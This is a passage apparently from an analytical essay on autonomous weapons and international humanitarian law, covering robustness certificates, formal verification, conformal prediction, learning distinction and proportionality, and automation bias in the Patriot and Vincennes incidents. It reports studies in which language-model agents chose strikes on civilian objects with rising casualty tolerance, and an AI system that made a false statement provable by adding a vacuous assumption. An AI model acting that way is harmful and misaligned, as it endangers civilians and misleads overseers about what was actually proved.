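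Cullen and colleagues also stress that a certificate shows only that an answer is stable. A model that labelled every signal "enemy radar" would receive a certificate for each answer, even when the signal came from a fishing boat. If an enemy has already altered a signal enough to fool the model, the software may certify the wrong answer. Certificates can also help attackers by showing them which alterations won't change the model's answer, so Cullen and colleagues recommend restricting access to them.

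Smoothing also reduces accuracy and takes time. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed models gave a correct answer with a certified radius of at least 0.5 for 49 per cent of images, and with a radius of 3 for only 12 per cent. Carlini and colleagues raised the first figure to 71 per cent in 2022 by using a second model to remove the noise. Engineers cannot calculate *pA* exactly, so the software estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 samples for each certificate. If a munition processed one sample every tenth of a second, it would need nearly three hours to certify a single signal.

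*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of those runs with a calculation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues report certification up to 494 times faster on small computers such as the Raspberry Pi 4, and a gain of that size would reduce three hours to about 20 seconds. They argue that the formal guarantee still holds. But the calculation treats part of the network as a straight-line function near the input, so a reviewer would want to know how accurate that approximation is for the munition's model.

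The munition can use smoothing in flight without a full certificate. With 100 noisy copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues' software abstained on 12 per cent of ImageNet images and gave an answer for the rest. An abstention would mean holding fire, which is safe for a fishing boat but also gives the enemy an easy way to protect a radar, with a signal that makes the model abstain. The main legal use of certified robustness is to help a commander foresee the effect of enemy countermeasures, which Directive 3000.09 requires testers to consider.

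### Proofs about a network

Smoothing gives a guarantee with high probability for one input at a time. Formal verification of neural networks aims at a proof that covers every input in a whole range. The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Take a tiny model with two inputs, *a* between 0.1 and 0.2 and *b* between 0.3 and 0.5, and the score

*s* = 0.4 + 3·max(0, 2*a* − *b*) + max(0, *b* − 2*a*).

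Over these ranges, 2*a* − *b* is at most 0.1 and *b* − 2*a* is at most 0.3, so the score is at most 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.0. If the munition fires at 0.9 or above, this calculation does not prove that it will hold fire. But 2*a* − *b* and *b* − 2*a* can never both be positive, because one is the negative of the other. The true highest score is 0.7, so the munition would never fire on any of these inputs. The method cannot prove this because it does not track how the terms are related, and in a deep network the lost information accumulates from layer to layer.

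Exact methods track those relations, but the computation they need grows quickly with network size. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported that no exact method had handled networks with more than about 100,000 neuron outputs, and that even networks of that size had to be trained in a way that limited their abilities. Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that methods that pass ranges through a network remained infeasible for complex designs or inputs made up of very many numbers.

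These limits matter less for a small classifier. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and took five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. Engineers could similarly give the radar munition's model a few measurements, such as frequency, pulse length and pulse interval, instead of a raw recording. They might then prove that it never matches a signal whose measurements fall within certain ranges. But the model would lose information that might help it tell a military radar from a civilian one.

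Such a proof would help meet the demand that people can anticipate what a weapon will strike, and it would hold even for signals no one had tested. It assumes that the sensor measures correctly and that the munition's software computes exactly what the verifier analysed. A one-line rule that blocks certain frequencies achieves the same thing as a proof that the munition ignores them, so that proof is less useful than it sounds. Verification adds more when a property is hard to enforce with a separate rule. One example is the property that small measurement errors never cause a civilian signal to be classified as a target.

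### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's scores to guarantee a limit on its error rate. Engineers set aside, say, 999 recordings of civilian transmitters that they did not use in training, and have the munition fire only on signals that score higher than all 999. If a new civilian signal comes from the same source as the recordings, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000, so its chance of drawing a strike is at most 1 in 1,000. The guarantee holds for any model, but with a poor one the munition would rarely fire at real radars either.

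This guarantee is an average over possible sets of recordings as well as over signals. If no scores tie, the chance that one particular set gives a true error rate above 1 in 1,000 is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37 per cent. Engineers who want 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than that need about 3,000 recordings, which is also the number of error-free trials that testers would need.

The average over signals is more troubling. Suppose 5 per cent of civilian transmitters are of a new type, and the munition wrongly strikes 1 in 50 of them but never strikes the rest. The overall error rate is 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000, so the munition meets the guarantee while putting owners of the new transmitters at 20 times the average risk. Engineers can set a separate threshold for each known type if they have enough recordings of it. But Foygel Barber and colleagues (2021) explain in *The limits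 of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* why no useful method can guarantee a given error rate for every individual input without further assumptions about the data.

A commander can use the average to estimate expected civilian harm over a flight, which bears on proportionality, but it does not guarantee that a particular strike is lawful. The average also no longer holds if the civilian signals change, because a new signal is then no longer equally likely to hold any rank. Some newer versions of the method adjust the threshold in response to errors, but they need prompt feedback. A munition that destroys itself on impact provides none, and the force that launched it may not learn for days what it hit.

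### Refusing to fire at unfamiliar signals

A weapon could guard against new conditions by holding fire whenever a signal looks unlike its training data, for example when it differs from the nearest recordings by more than a set limit. This would apply Schmitt and Thurnher's rule that a weapon should hold fire when a reasonable attacker would hesitate.

Engineers can set the limit so that the munition refuses only a known share of familiar signals, perhaps 5 per cent. They cannot in general bound how many unfamiliar signals get through, because they have no recordings of them. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) asked whether a method given enough familiar data would come close to the best detector available to it, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turned out to be. They proved that in several settings no method can do this, including when familiar and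 unfamiliar inputs overlap.

The radar munition shows why overlap rules out a guarantee. Suppose enemy radars sometimes send a certain signal. In one possible future only enemy radars send it, and in another a new fishing-boat radar sends it too. The training data are the same in both, so the detector must treat the signal the same way, although firing at it may be right in the first future and wrong in the second. More data about enemy radars would not help the detector distinguish the two futures.

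Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is possible, and noted that the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. If every new civilian radar looked quite different from the familiar signals, a detector could work well. Their results rule out a general guarantee, so a state that relies on a detector has to say which unfamiliar signals it expects and why they would differ detectably from familiar ones.

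An imperfect detector can still prevent much harm. In the earlier example, ten boats with a new radar raised the chance of at least one false match per flight to about 91 per cent. A detector that stopped four in five mistakes on those boats would lower that chance to about 45 per cent, but few commanders could accept the remaining risk near a busy port.

### An enemy who adapts

Go shows how hard it is to defend a learned system against an opponent who studies it. The Go program KataGo plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a second program to exploit KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of the games between them. It won by finding positions that led KataGo to make serious blunders, although it was not good at Go itself.

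In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues then tried to repair the weakness. They trained the program on hand-built examples of the losing positions, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and changed the type of network. Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick. Go should have been a favourable case, since its rules never change and a program can practise against itself for millions of games. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues described much the same cycle in image classification, with each defence countering particular attacks and researchers then finding others.

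These researchers' attackers could play against the target program as often as they needed, and an enemy would not usually have that access. But an army that recovered an unexploded munition might copy its model and test signals on it in a laboratory. An attack found this way would work on every munition with that model. States could limit the damage by erasing the model when a munition fails, changing models often or refusing to rely on the model alone.

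### Fixed limits around a learned part

Engineers can also put the learned model inside ordinary software that restricts what it can do. The munition would fire only if all of these conditions held:

inside the search area, and before the time limit, and within the permitted frequencies, and *f(x)* ≥ *τ*.

The model controls only the last condition. However badly it errs, it cannot cause a strike outside the area, after the time limit or on another frequency. The proof is short and does not depend on the model, so it also works for models too large for anyone to verify or explain. The ICRC's proposed limits on area, duration and type of target could take this form, as could the directive's requirement that a weapon stay within the time and area its commander intends.

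The guarantee depends on accurate position data. If an enemy transmits false GPS signals, software that works correctly may still place the munition inside the search area when it is outside. Engineers can allow for a known maximum error by leaving a margin inside the boundary. If the error is at most 500 metres and the search area is 10 by 10 kilometres, the munition's measured position would have to stay within the inner 9 by 9 kilometres, or 81 per cent of the area. If the enemy was jamming the first navigation system, engineers would need a second one to justify the 500-metre limit.

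Limits reduce errors inside the area only to the extent that they exclude transmitters the model would misidentify. Suppose 20 of the 200 civilian transmitters in range use permitted frequencies. If the model's error rate on those 20 is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one false match falls from 18 to 2 per cent. But those 20 are also the most like military radars. If they account for all of the model's mistakes, their error rate is about 1 in 100 and the chance is still 18 per cent. Testers therefore have to measure errors on the transmitters that pass the fixed rules, and a commander should not assume that a narrower rule has made the model safer.

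### What a proof has to state

Proofs about the fixed software are becoming much easier to produce. Verifying a program used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The part of the munition's software that checks position, time and frequency could be far simpler than many of these libraries, so a state would have little excuse for leaving it unproved.

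With the libraries, unlike with a weapon, people already knew what to prove. Programmers had written tests that feed each library large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash. Not crashing means much the same for every program, whereas no existing test defines what it means for a weapon not to strike civilians.

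Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating what the software should do. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but their examples are convincing. In one, an AI system had to formalise the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51", when the right answer is 45. The system added the assumption that *x* was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement applied to nothing and could be proved. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a benchmark in which AI-written models of real software had almost perfect syntax but matched the code only about 46 per cent of the time.

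The same thing could happen with a weapon. If engineers define a civilian transmitter as any transmitter the model scores below *τ*, they can immediately prove that the munition never fires at a civilian transmitter. The proof would be valid even if the model's scores were random.

Whether a target is civilian depends on facts about the world, but the munition has access only to sensor readings. Suppose a fishing boat and an enemy radar can produce the same reading. Software that responds only to that reading must either fire at both or at neither. The munition could therefore be proven never to strike a civilian only if it held fire on every reading that a civilian object could produce. Developers would have to list those readings in advance, including those from civilian radars that nobody has built yet. The munition might then never fire at many kinds of target.

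Engineers can state narrower requirements formally, and some of these would protect civilians.

| Requirement | Can engineers state it in terms of the munition's data? | What a proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Never fire outside the search area | Yes, as a set of coordinates | Whether the navigation system is right |
| Never fire within 500 metres of a listed hospital | Yes, if the target's position is also available | Hospitals missing from the list, and whether 500 metres is enough |
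| Never match a signal in a given frequency band | Yes | Civilian transmitters on other frequencies |
| Wrongly match fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian transmitters | Only with a formal description of the signals it will meet | Whether that description fits the area on the day |
| Do not strike civilians | No | |

The error-rate requirement allows some mistakes, but proving that the munition meets it would still require a mathematical description of how often each kind of signal occurs wherever a force might use the munition. Engineers can estimate those frequencies from recordings, and their evidence is then only as good as the recordings, whatever software checks the proof.

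Legal reviewers would therefore have to examine the statement as closely as the proof. For the hospital rule, they would ask who keeps the list, how quickly new field hospitals are added, and what evidence supports 500 metres for this warhead. An AI system could draft the rule and prove that the software obeys it, but a new field hospital would still be unprotected until somebody added it to the list.

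## Can a machine learn who and what may be attacked?

Although engineers cannot write "do not strike civilians" as a formal requirement, people often use machine learning for categories they can recognise but cannot define. An armed force could train a model to find the pattern in thousands of scenes that military lawyers had labelled "lawful target" or "protected".

A machine could fail to learn who and what may be attacked for three reasons. Sensors may not record the fact that determines whether a target is lawful, although better sensors might. Lawyers may disagree about whether the target is lawful, which leaves no agreed label to train on. Or the label may express a value judgment, which some people think is not a fact that a model could learn. How serious each obstacle is depends on the target.

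| Case | What settles its legal status | Can sensors detect it? | Can it change before the strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy submarine or military radar | What kind of object it is | Usually, from its sound or signal | Rarely, though the crew may surrender |
| Civilian truck carrying troops | Who is in it and what the enemy will use it for next | Troops sometimes, plans hardly ever | Yes, within the hour |
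| Civilian taking weapons from a base | Whether the theft is meant to help the enemy | The theft yes, the motive seldom | Yes, when the participation ends |
| Wounded or surrendering soldier | Whether the soldier is defenceless or has clearly expressed surrender | Often from close up, seldom from far away | Yes, within seconds |
| Proportionality of a strike | Expected civilian harm, anticipated advantage, and whether the harm is excessive | Only part of the expected harm | Yes, as people move and the war develops |

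### Submarines and radars

The ICRC accepts that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that searches for the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of one type of military submarine. Sparrow (2015), a philosopher at Monash University, adds in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that civilian objects resembling a submarine are very rare underwater and that every ship has its own acoustic profile. A navy can label its recordings without legal dispute, and the classification involves no value judgment. The argument from context therefore has little force here, and testers can count most of the remaining errors.

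Even these targets have people in or near them, and those people may surrender. A submarine's crew may do so by surfacing, flying a white flag and moving onto the deck or into the boats. The American CAPTOR mine largely avoided the risk of attacking a crew surrendering this way because it attacked only submerged submarines. The radar munition senses only radio signals, so it cannot detect a crew standing with raised hands beside a radar that is still transmitting.

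### A truck that carries troops for an hour

A civilian truck that the enemy requisitions to take soldiers to the front is a military objective only while the enemy uses it that way. Suppose 30 trucks of the same type are on a road, six carrying troops and 24 carrying families out of the area. A model that recognises this type of truck perfectly will identify all 30 as targets, and four in five of its strikes will hit civilians. The ICRC warns of this risk with weapons that search for utility trucks taken over by soldiers.

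Better sensors could supply much of the missing information. A drone might watch soldiers climb into a truck, follow it, and check again just before the strike. Its target profile would then include the soldiers as well as the truck, so the attack would depend less on a forecast made when the weapon was activated. If a canvas cover hid the soldiers, or the drone lost sight of the truck for a time, the attack would again depend more on that forecast.

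The return journey is harder to classify. An empty truck on its way to collect more soldiers may be a military objective by purpose, while one returning to its owner is not, and the two look the same. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* treats a building that the enemy has stopped using as civilian unless there is evidence of future use. If the same reasoning applies to the truck, its status depends on evidence of the enemy's plans, which might come from an intercepted order but not from a camera.

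Lawyers also disagree about how to treat objects that soldiers and civilians share. The Lieber Institute describes two main approaches to an apartment building in which the enemy uses only some of the flats. Engineers who labelled images of such buildings would have to choose one approach, and a model trained on those labels would reproduce their choice even though the law is unsettled.

### A civilian who takes weapons from a base

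In the ICRC's example of the weapons thief, the law protects a civilian who steals for personal gain but not one who steals to help the enemy. Suppose engineers had recordings of 1,000 such thefts, 700 of them by people helping the enemy, and the two groups looked the same on camera. The model could do no better than give every thief a score of 0.7. Depending on the threshold, the weapon would attack either all of them, including the 300 whom the law protects, or none. More recordings would make the score more precise but would not help the model tell the two groups apart.

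Such recordings would also be hard to label. Soldiers can ask a captured thief about his motive, but if they kill him they may never learn it. A force could instead train the model on its own past strikes, but the model would then learn whom the force had attacked, not necessarily whom the law allowed it to attack. Ulgen, in *Technological Innovations and the Changing Character of Warfare*, reports that the rules for American drone operations in Pakistan and Afghanistan allowed strikes on armed men of military age thought to be associated with suspicious activity, even if nobody knew who they were. A model trained on those strikes could learn to treat such men as lawful targets.

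Many other ways of taking part in hostilities are hard to recognize. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article that defends autonomous weapons, mentions keeping lookout, calling in mortar fire by mobile phone, carrying supplies to combat units and laying improvised explosives. A person on a phone may be directing fire or talking to a relative.

A soldier at the gate of the base can at least stop the thief and ask questions, but a pilot overhead cannot and in this case may judge no better than a machine.

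### Wounded and surrendering soldiers

Surrender seems better suited to machine learning because, as Heller pointed out, it depends on visible signs. Additional Protocol I protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, machines can reliably recognise signs such as laying down weapons and raising hands, and some autonomous platforms already do.

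Sparrow saw no reason in principle why a machine could not recognise surrender, but expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades. One reason was that computers were poor at recognising objects while moving through smoke and changing light. This argument has weakened as computer vision has improved considerably since 2015. Sparrow's other reason was that the signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit. An observer has to recognise that soldiers intend to stop fighting, that they want the other side to know, and that they are trying to make this so plain that missing it would be unreasonable.

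States do not agree on what a white flag means. The ICRC lists Belgium, Cameroon and France among those that treat it as surrender, and Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States among those that treat it as a wish to negotiate. Engineers could avoid choosing between these views by having the weapon hold fire whenever it detects a white flag. Ambiguous movements are more difficult, because, as the ICRC points out, a soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. If the weapon can wait, a few more seconds of video might show which the soldier is doing.

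Some soldiers also pretend to surrender, which is illegal. Sparrow notes that if a weapon spared everyone who appeared to surrender, troops could fake surrender whenever it approached and resume fighting once it left. Sincere surrenders are also a problem, because a drone cannot take prisoners. If no troops come to collect the soldiers who surrendered, Sparrow thinks they may rejoin the war after a reasonable time.

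Signs of surrender are clearer for some vehicles. Tank crews typically turn the turret to the rear, open the hatches and get on top of the tank or beside it. Warships use flags and lights. Sparrow finds no widely agreed signal for aircraft, although *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* says a pilot can surrender by waggling the wings. Sparrow also considers "surrender beacons", radio transmitters that would send an agreed signal. These would make surrender easy to recognize, but insurgents would be unlikely to have them, and a soldier who had lost one would still depend on the machine recognizing raised hands as surrender.

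A badly wounded soldier who keeps fighting remains a lawful target, but one who is out of the fight may give no sign of it. The ICRC notes that wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy to seek medical care. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that the Protocol protects people who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, which depends on what the attacker can reasonably know. The standard is therefore higher for infantry clearing a trench than for a pilot in a fast jet, and the article applies the same reasoning to weapons with limited sensors. This reading is reasonable, but a force should not be able to reduce its duties by fitting worse sensors. The duty to choose weapons with care limits its ability to do so, at least where a better-equipped weapon is available.

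A ship can also surrender after a weapon has been launched at it. A heavy torpedo may run for up to 40 minutes at maximum range. If the ship surrenders in that time and the torpedo still hits it, Sparrow regards the deaths as a tragedy but not a war crime, because the ship was a lawful target at launch. Sparrow describes a torpedo used this way as being on a "tight leash", and an underwater drone that hunts military ships across a wide area as being on a "long leash". The person who launches the drone has little idea whether a ship it finds will already have surrendered, so it is much more important that the drone can recognise surrender itself.

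Even if everyone agreed on the signs of surrender, somebody would have to decide how many missed surrenders were acceptable. Sparrow considers three standards: what soldiers actually achieve, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, and near perfection. Suppose soldiers now miss 10 per cent of surrenders and would miss 4 per cent if they made every reasonable effort. A model that misses 6 per cent meets only the first standard. Someone who wants to minimise deaths might still use it, because it would spare more people than soldiers do now, but someone who thinks every surrendering soldier is owed a reasonable effort would not.

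### Proportionality as a learning problem

A proportionality decision includes a prediction of civilian harm, which a model could learn to make. Investigators can sometimes count the dead after a strike, and engineers could train a model on those counts along with the type of building and the time of day. Military advantage is harder to learn because nobody can observe how the war would have gone without the strike. A model could learn what harm counts as excessive only from people's judgments.

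De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested how closely such judgments agree. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes the participants as 289 academics from 11 countries who specialised in the law or philosophy of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. All of them read two wartime scenarios and judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

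De Wijze and colleagues assessed whether the experts agreed with each other, whether their answers responded to relevant facts, and whether they resisted bias. The academics and officers, unlike the lay people, responded well to the relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group reached a reasonable level of agreement. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024), which reports an experiment on targeted killings with 331 lawyers and legal academics, also found that judgments of proportionality respond to relevant facts.

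Two scenarios are a small sample, and real commanders have staff and legal advisers who may narrow their differences. Still, the result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to train a model on expert answers. The model could learn that a more valuable target justifies more harm, but not how much more, because the experts disagree about that.

Suppose four officers consider the same target and give 2, 5, 10 and 40 as the highest acceptable number of civilian deaths. A model trained to minimise squared error would output their mean, 14.25. One trained to minimise absolute error could output any number from 5 to 10. The choice of error measure, which engineers usually treat as a technical detail, would therefore help decide how many civilians the weapon was allowed to kill. So would the choice of officers, since American answers would probably produce a higher limit than Israeli ones. Raanan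 Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute that they had hoped experts would help them find a number for converting military value into permitted casualties, "but they couldn't".

However, a state may not need a number that everyone accepts as correct. It could set the limit at 2, the strictest of the four answers, and none of the officers would consider an attack within that limit excessive. The limit would also rule out many attacks that most of them would allow. Disagreement therefore makes it difficult for a machine to match human judgment, but less difficult to stay within the range that people accept.

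People who see proportionality as a value judgment may reject this too. The ICRC describes the assessments behind distinction as "values-based", and one could say the same of deciding whether harm is "excessive". On this view, a model trained on verdicts predicts what people would say and does not judge anything. Even if experts agreed about every past case and a model matched them all, it might still fail in a new kind of case, with no verdict to learn from. Apart from that risk, the objection would be that a prediction cannot take the place of a person's judgment, which is the argument from duty again.

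The experiment has led some scholars to ask whether proportionality should be about numbers at all. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, proposes viewing it through virtue ethics, which concerns the character of the person who acts. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute suggests focusing on the steps a force takes before an attack and on how it investigates the harm afterwards. Software could enforce some of those steps, for example by blocking a launch until someone has entered a recent estimate of the number of civilians nearby.

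### How language models handle the law of war

Large language models can often apply legal rules to a written description. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. The scenarios included dilemmas about human shields, cultural sites and infrastructure with both civilian and military uses. Military law experts annotated each one. Where a legal constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a lawful recommendation 92.0 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 per cent, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B 31.0 per cent. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of the violations.

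A score of 92 per cent is low for a weapon. If a model faced ten such situations in one operation and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be about 57 per cent. A small munition may have room only for a small model, and Li and colleagues found that performance fell sharply when they compressed models to save memory. It also fell sharply when they removed information from the scenarios. Having the models reason explicitly before answering helped them avoid violations.

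The scenarios supply facts that a weapon would have to establish for itself, as Arkin's simulation of the ethical governor did. The scores also measure agreement with the annotators, so a high score on proportionality may not mean much if other experts would have answered differently.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied how models choose targets as a crisis unfolds. In 90 simulations across three regions, agents based on GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 all targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. A measure of the models' tolerance for civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

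Newer models have replaced all three, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how models adapted for military use would behave. The increase over time is still a reason to test whole operations as well as single decisions. Neither study tested whether a model could recognise a situation from images. No public study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often vision models recognise surrender, wounds or hostile acts in battlefield footage.

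DARPA's In the Moment programme addresses the lack of agreed answers by matching a model to a chosen decision-maker. Medical triage is a common test case because it often has no single right answer. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a dataset that labels each choice as reflecting a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), researchers set a model to give high priority to "moral desert" (what people deserve), and it chose to treat a thief after the person who had tried to stop the thief. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), which the programme funded, applied the approach to choosing health insurance.

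A force could similarly give a weapon its commander's tolerance for civilian harm. The model would then have a definite answer to learn, even if other commanders disagreed with that answer. This fits the US position, in which the weapon carries out a person's judgment. But a close match with the commander's choices would not show that the weapon's choices were right, because the commander might be wrong.

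Another DARPA programme, ASIMOV, aims to develop benchmarks for measuring how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to carry it out. Such benchmarks could help reviewers decide which tasks a weapon should not be given, although somebody would still have to choose the values the benchmarks are based on. DARPA does not appear to have published final results from either programme.

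### Holding fire in doubt

A weapon could avoid many of these difficulties by holding fire in every hard case. The Protocol presumes civilian status in cases of doubt. Ulgen thinks this presumption emphasises the need for human assessment, but a default rule is also fairly easy to program.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* develops this reply for wars in which fighters wear no uniforms. Soldiers in such wars must often wait for someone to commit a violent act before attacking them. A weapon could likewise treat everyone as a civilian until it detected them pointing a weapon at friendly troops or at people whom the law protects. It would not attack lookouts or weapons thieves, even when they were helping the enemy. That would be lawful, because IHL permits attacks on such people but does not require them.

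This works if the model is uncertain when it should be. A thief who scores 0.7 is safe from a weapon that fires only at 0.95 or above. But a model can be confident and wrong. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* imagines a drone that attacks a headquarters and kills three to five civilians because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The article defends the drone by arguing that a bomb would kill all of the five to ten civilians usually in the building. That is a good argument for choosing the drone over the bomb if those are the only options and either attack would be lawful. The example also shows that a rule about doubt would not protect a cleaner whom the model confidently identifies as a gunman. Software that refuses unfamiliar inputs might catch some of these errors, but engineers cannot guarantee that it would.

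Caution also makes a weapon less useful militarily. Sparrow expects that if a weapon attacks only troops who are firing, they will stop firing whenever it comes near, which they may lawfully do. The weapon could still suppress enemy fire, but it could not attack troops who were dug in or on the move. It might also be unable to protect a convoy from an ambush until the attackers had raised their weapons.

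The equivalent rule for proportionality would be to block any strike that might harm a civilian. The weapon would then have no civilian harm to weigh against military advantage, so it would not need a numerical threshold for "excessive" harm. It would still have to detect whether anyone was sheltering in the cellar next door, which a camera cannot show. In a city, a weapon that followed this rule strictly could hardly ever fire at anything near a building. The rule would prevent far fewer strikes at sea or over an empty desert.

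The optimists' cautious weapon would therefore be much like the one the ICRC would allow, since both would mainly attack objects such as submarines, radars and tanks, away from civilians. The main difference is that the optimists would let the weapon shoot someone who was firing at troops, whereas the ICRC would ban any autonomous weapon that targets people. Tests could measure how often a model confuses that person with a civilian shooting at looters, or fails to detect that the person has dropped the rifle, but no armed force appears to have published any such results.

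## How well does human judgment work in practice?

Even a weapon that holds fire when in doubt needs somebody to decide where it may search and when to call it off. On most readings of the law, that person must judge whether the attack is lawful. People who work with machines can fail at this by following a machine that is wrong, which researchers call automation bias, or by rejecting one that is right, which they call algorithm aversion. The evidence comes from a few military accidents, some experiments with volunteers and disputed reporting from Gaza.

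### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) counts these as two of 11 engagements. That is 18 per cent, but with so few engagements the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent.

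Patriot classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a "second look" before any further shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until somebody made it ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that the units were in automatic mode. A launcher fired at once. Its missile found no target where the false track had been and hit the F-18.

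The second look put a person between the machine and the shot, but that person took the decisive step without realising it. Requiring a person to approve each shot does not fully solve the problem either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and that an operator confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track.

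Hawley, an engineering psychologist whose laboratory studied the shootings for the Army, puts much of the blame on how the Army prepared its crews. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut crews' training and staffed them with less experienced people. It taught them to trust the system without question and drilled them in fixed procedures. Hawley had warned about such problems in a 1992 paper. But he doubts that training can fully solve them, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours while nothing happens. A general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. The Army later taught operators to question the system's classifications, yet in 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the script.

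### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had performed as designed and collected accurate data. The investigation found that the airliner was climbing at 383 knots and transmitted its assigned transponder code from take-off until the missiles hit it.

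The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats when the aircraft took off from an airfield that Iran used for both military and civilian flights. It flew towards the ship and did not answer warnings. An operator picked up a military transponder code and reported an F-14 fighter. The code may have come from another aircraft, because the operator had aimed the query at the airfield and had to move it by hand to follow the airliner. One officer suggested that it might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room challenged the identification. Another crew member then reported that the aircraft was descending, and 20 to 30 seconds later the captain decided to fire. He had first heard of the possible threat less than five minutes earlier.

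The official record does not support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, which they say the crew failed to recognise. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify the type of aircraft, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment". The crew misread accurate data, but they did not overrule a correct identification by Aegis.

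Crowe thought that neither the F-14 report nor the wrong altitude was likely to have been decisive, and he found no culpable conduct aboard. He had a stake in the account, since he had first told the public that the airliner was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. He still recommended work on the displays, including a way for the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces both this accident and the Patriot shootings partly to flaws in how the military develops and buys software. Better engineering might therefore prevent some human errors, such as a crew misreading a poor display.

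### Experiments on automation bias

Accident reports cover cases in which people failed, but not those in which an operator stopped a bad shot. Experiments can count both. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task; Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who worked on Directive 3000.09. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they saw ten partly hidden aircraft for 10 or 7 seconds each and gave a first answer. In most rounds they then received advice, right or wrong at random, that was described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it.

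People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who got every practice round right changed their answers about 18 per cent of the time, while those who got none right did so over 25 per cent of the time. The skilled group also followed an AI that had undergone extensive testing more often than one still in testing, but the unskilled group hardly distinguished between them.

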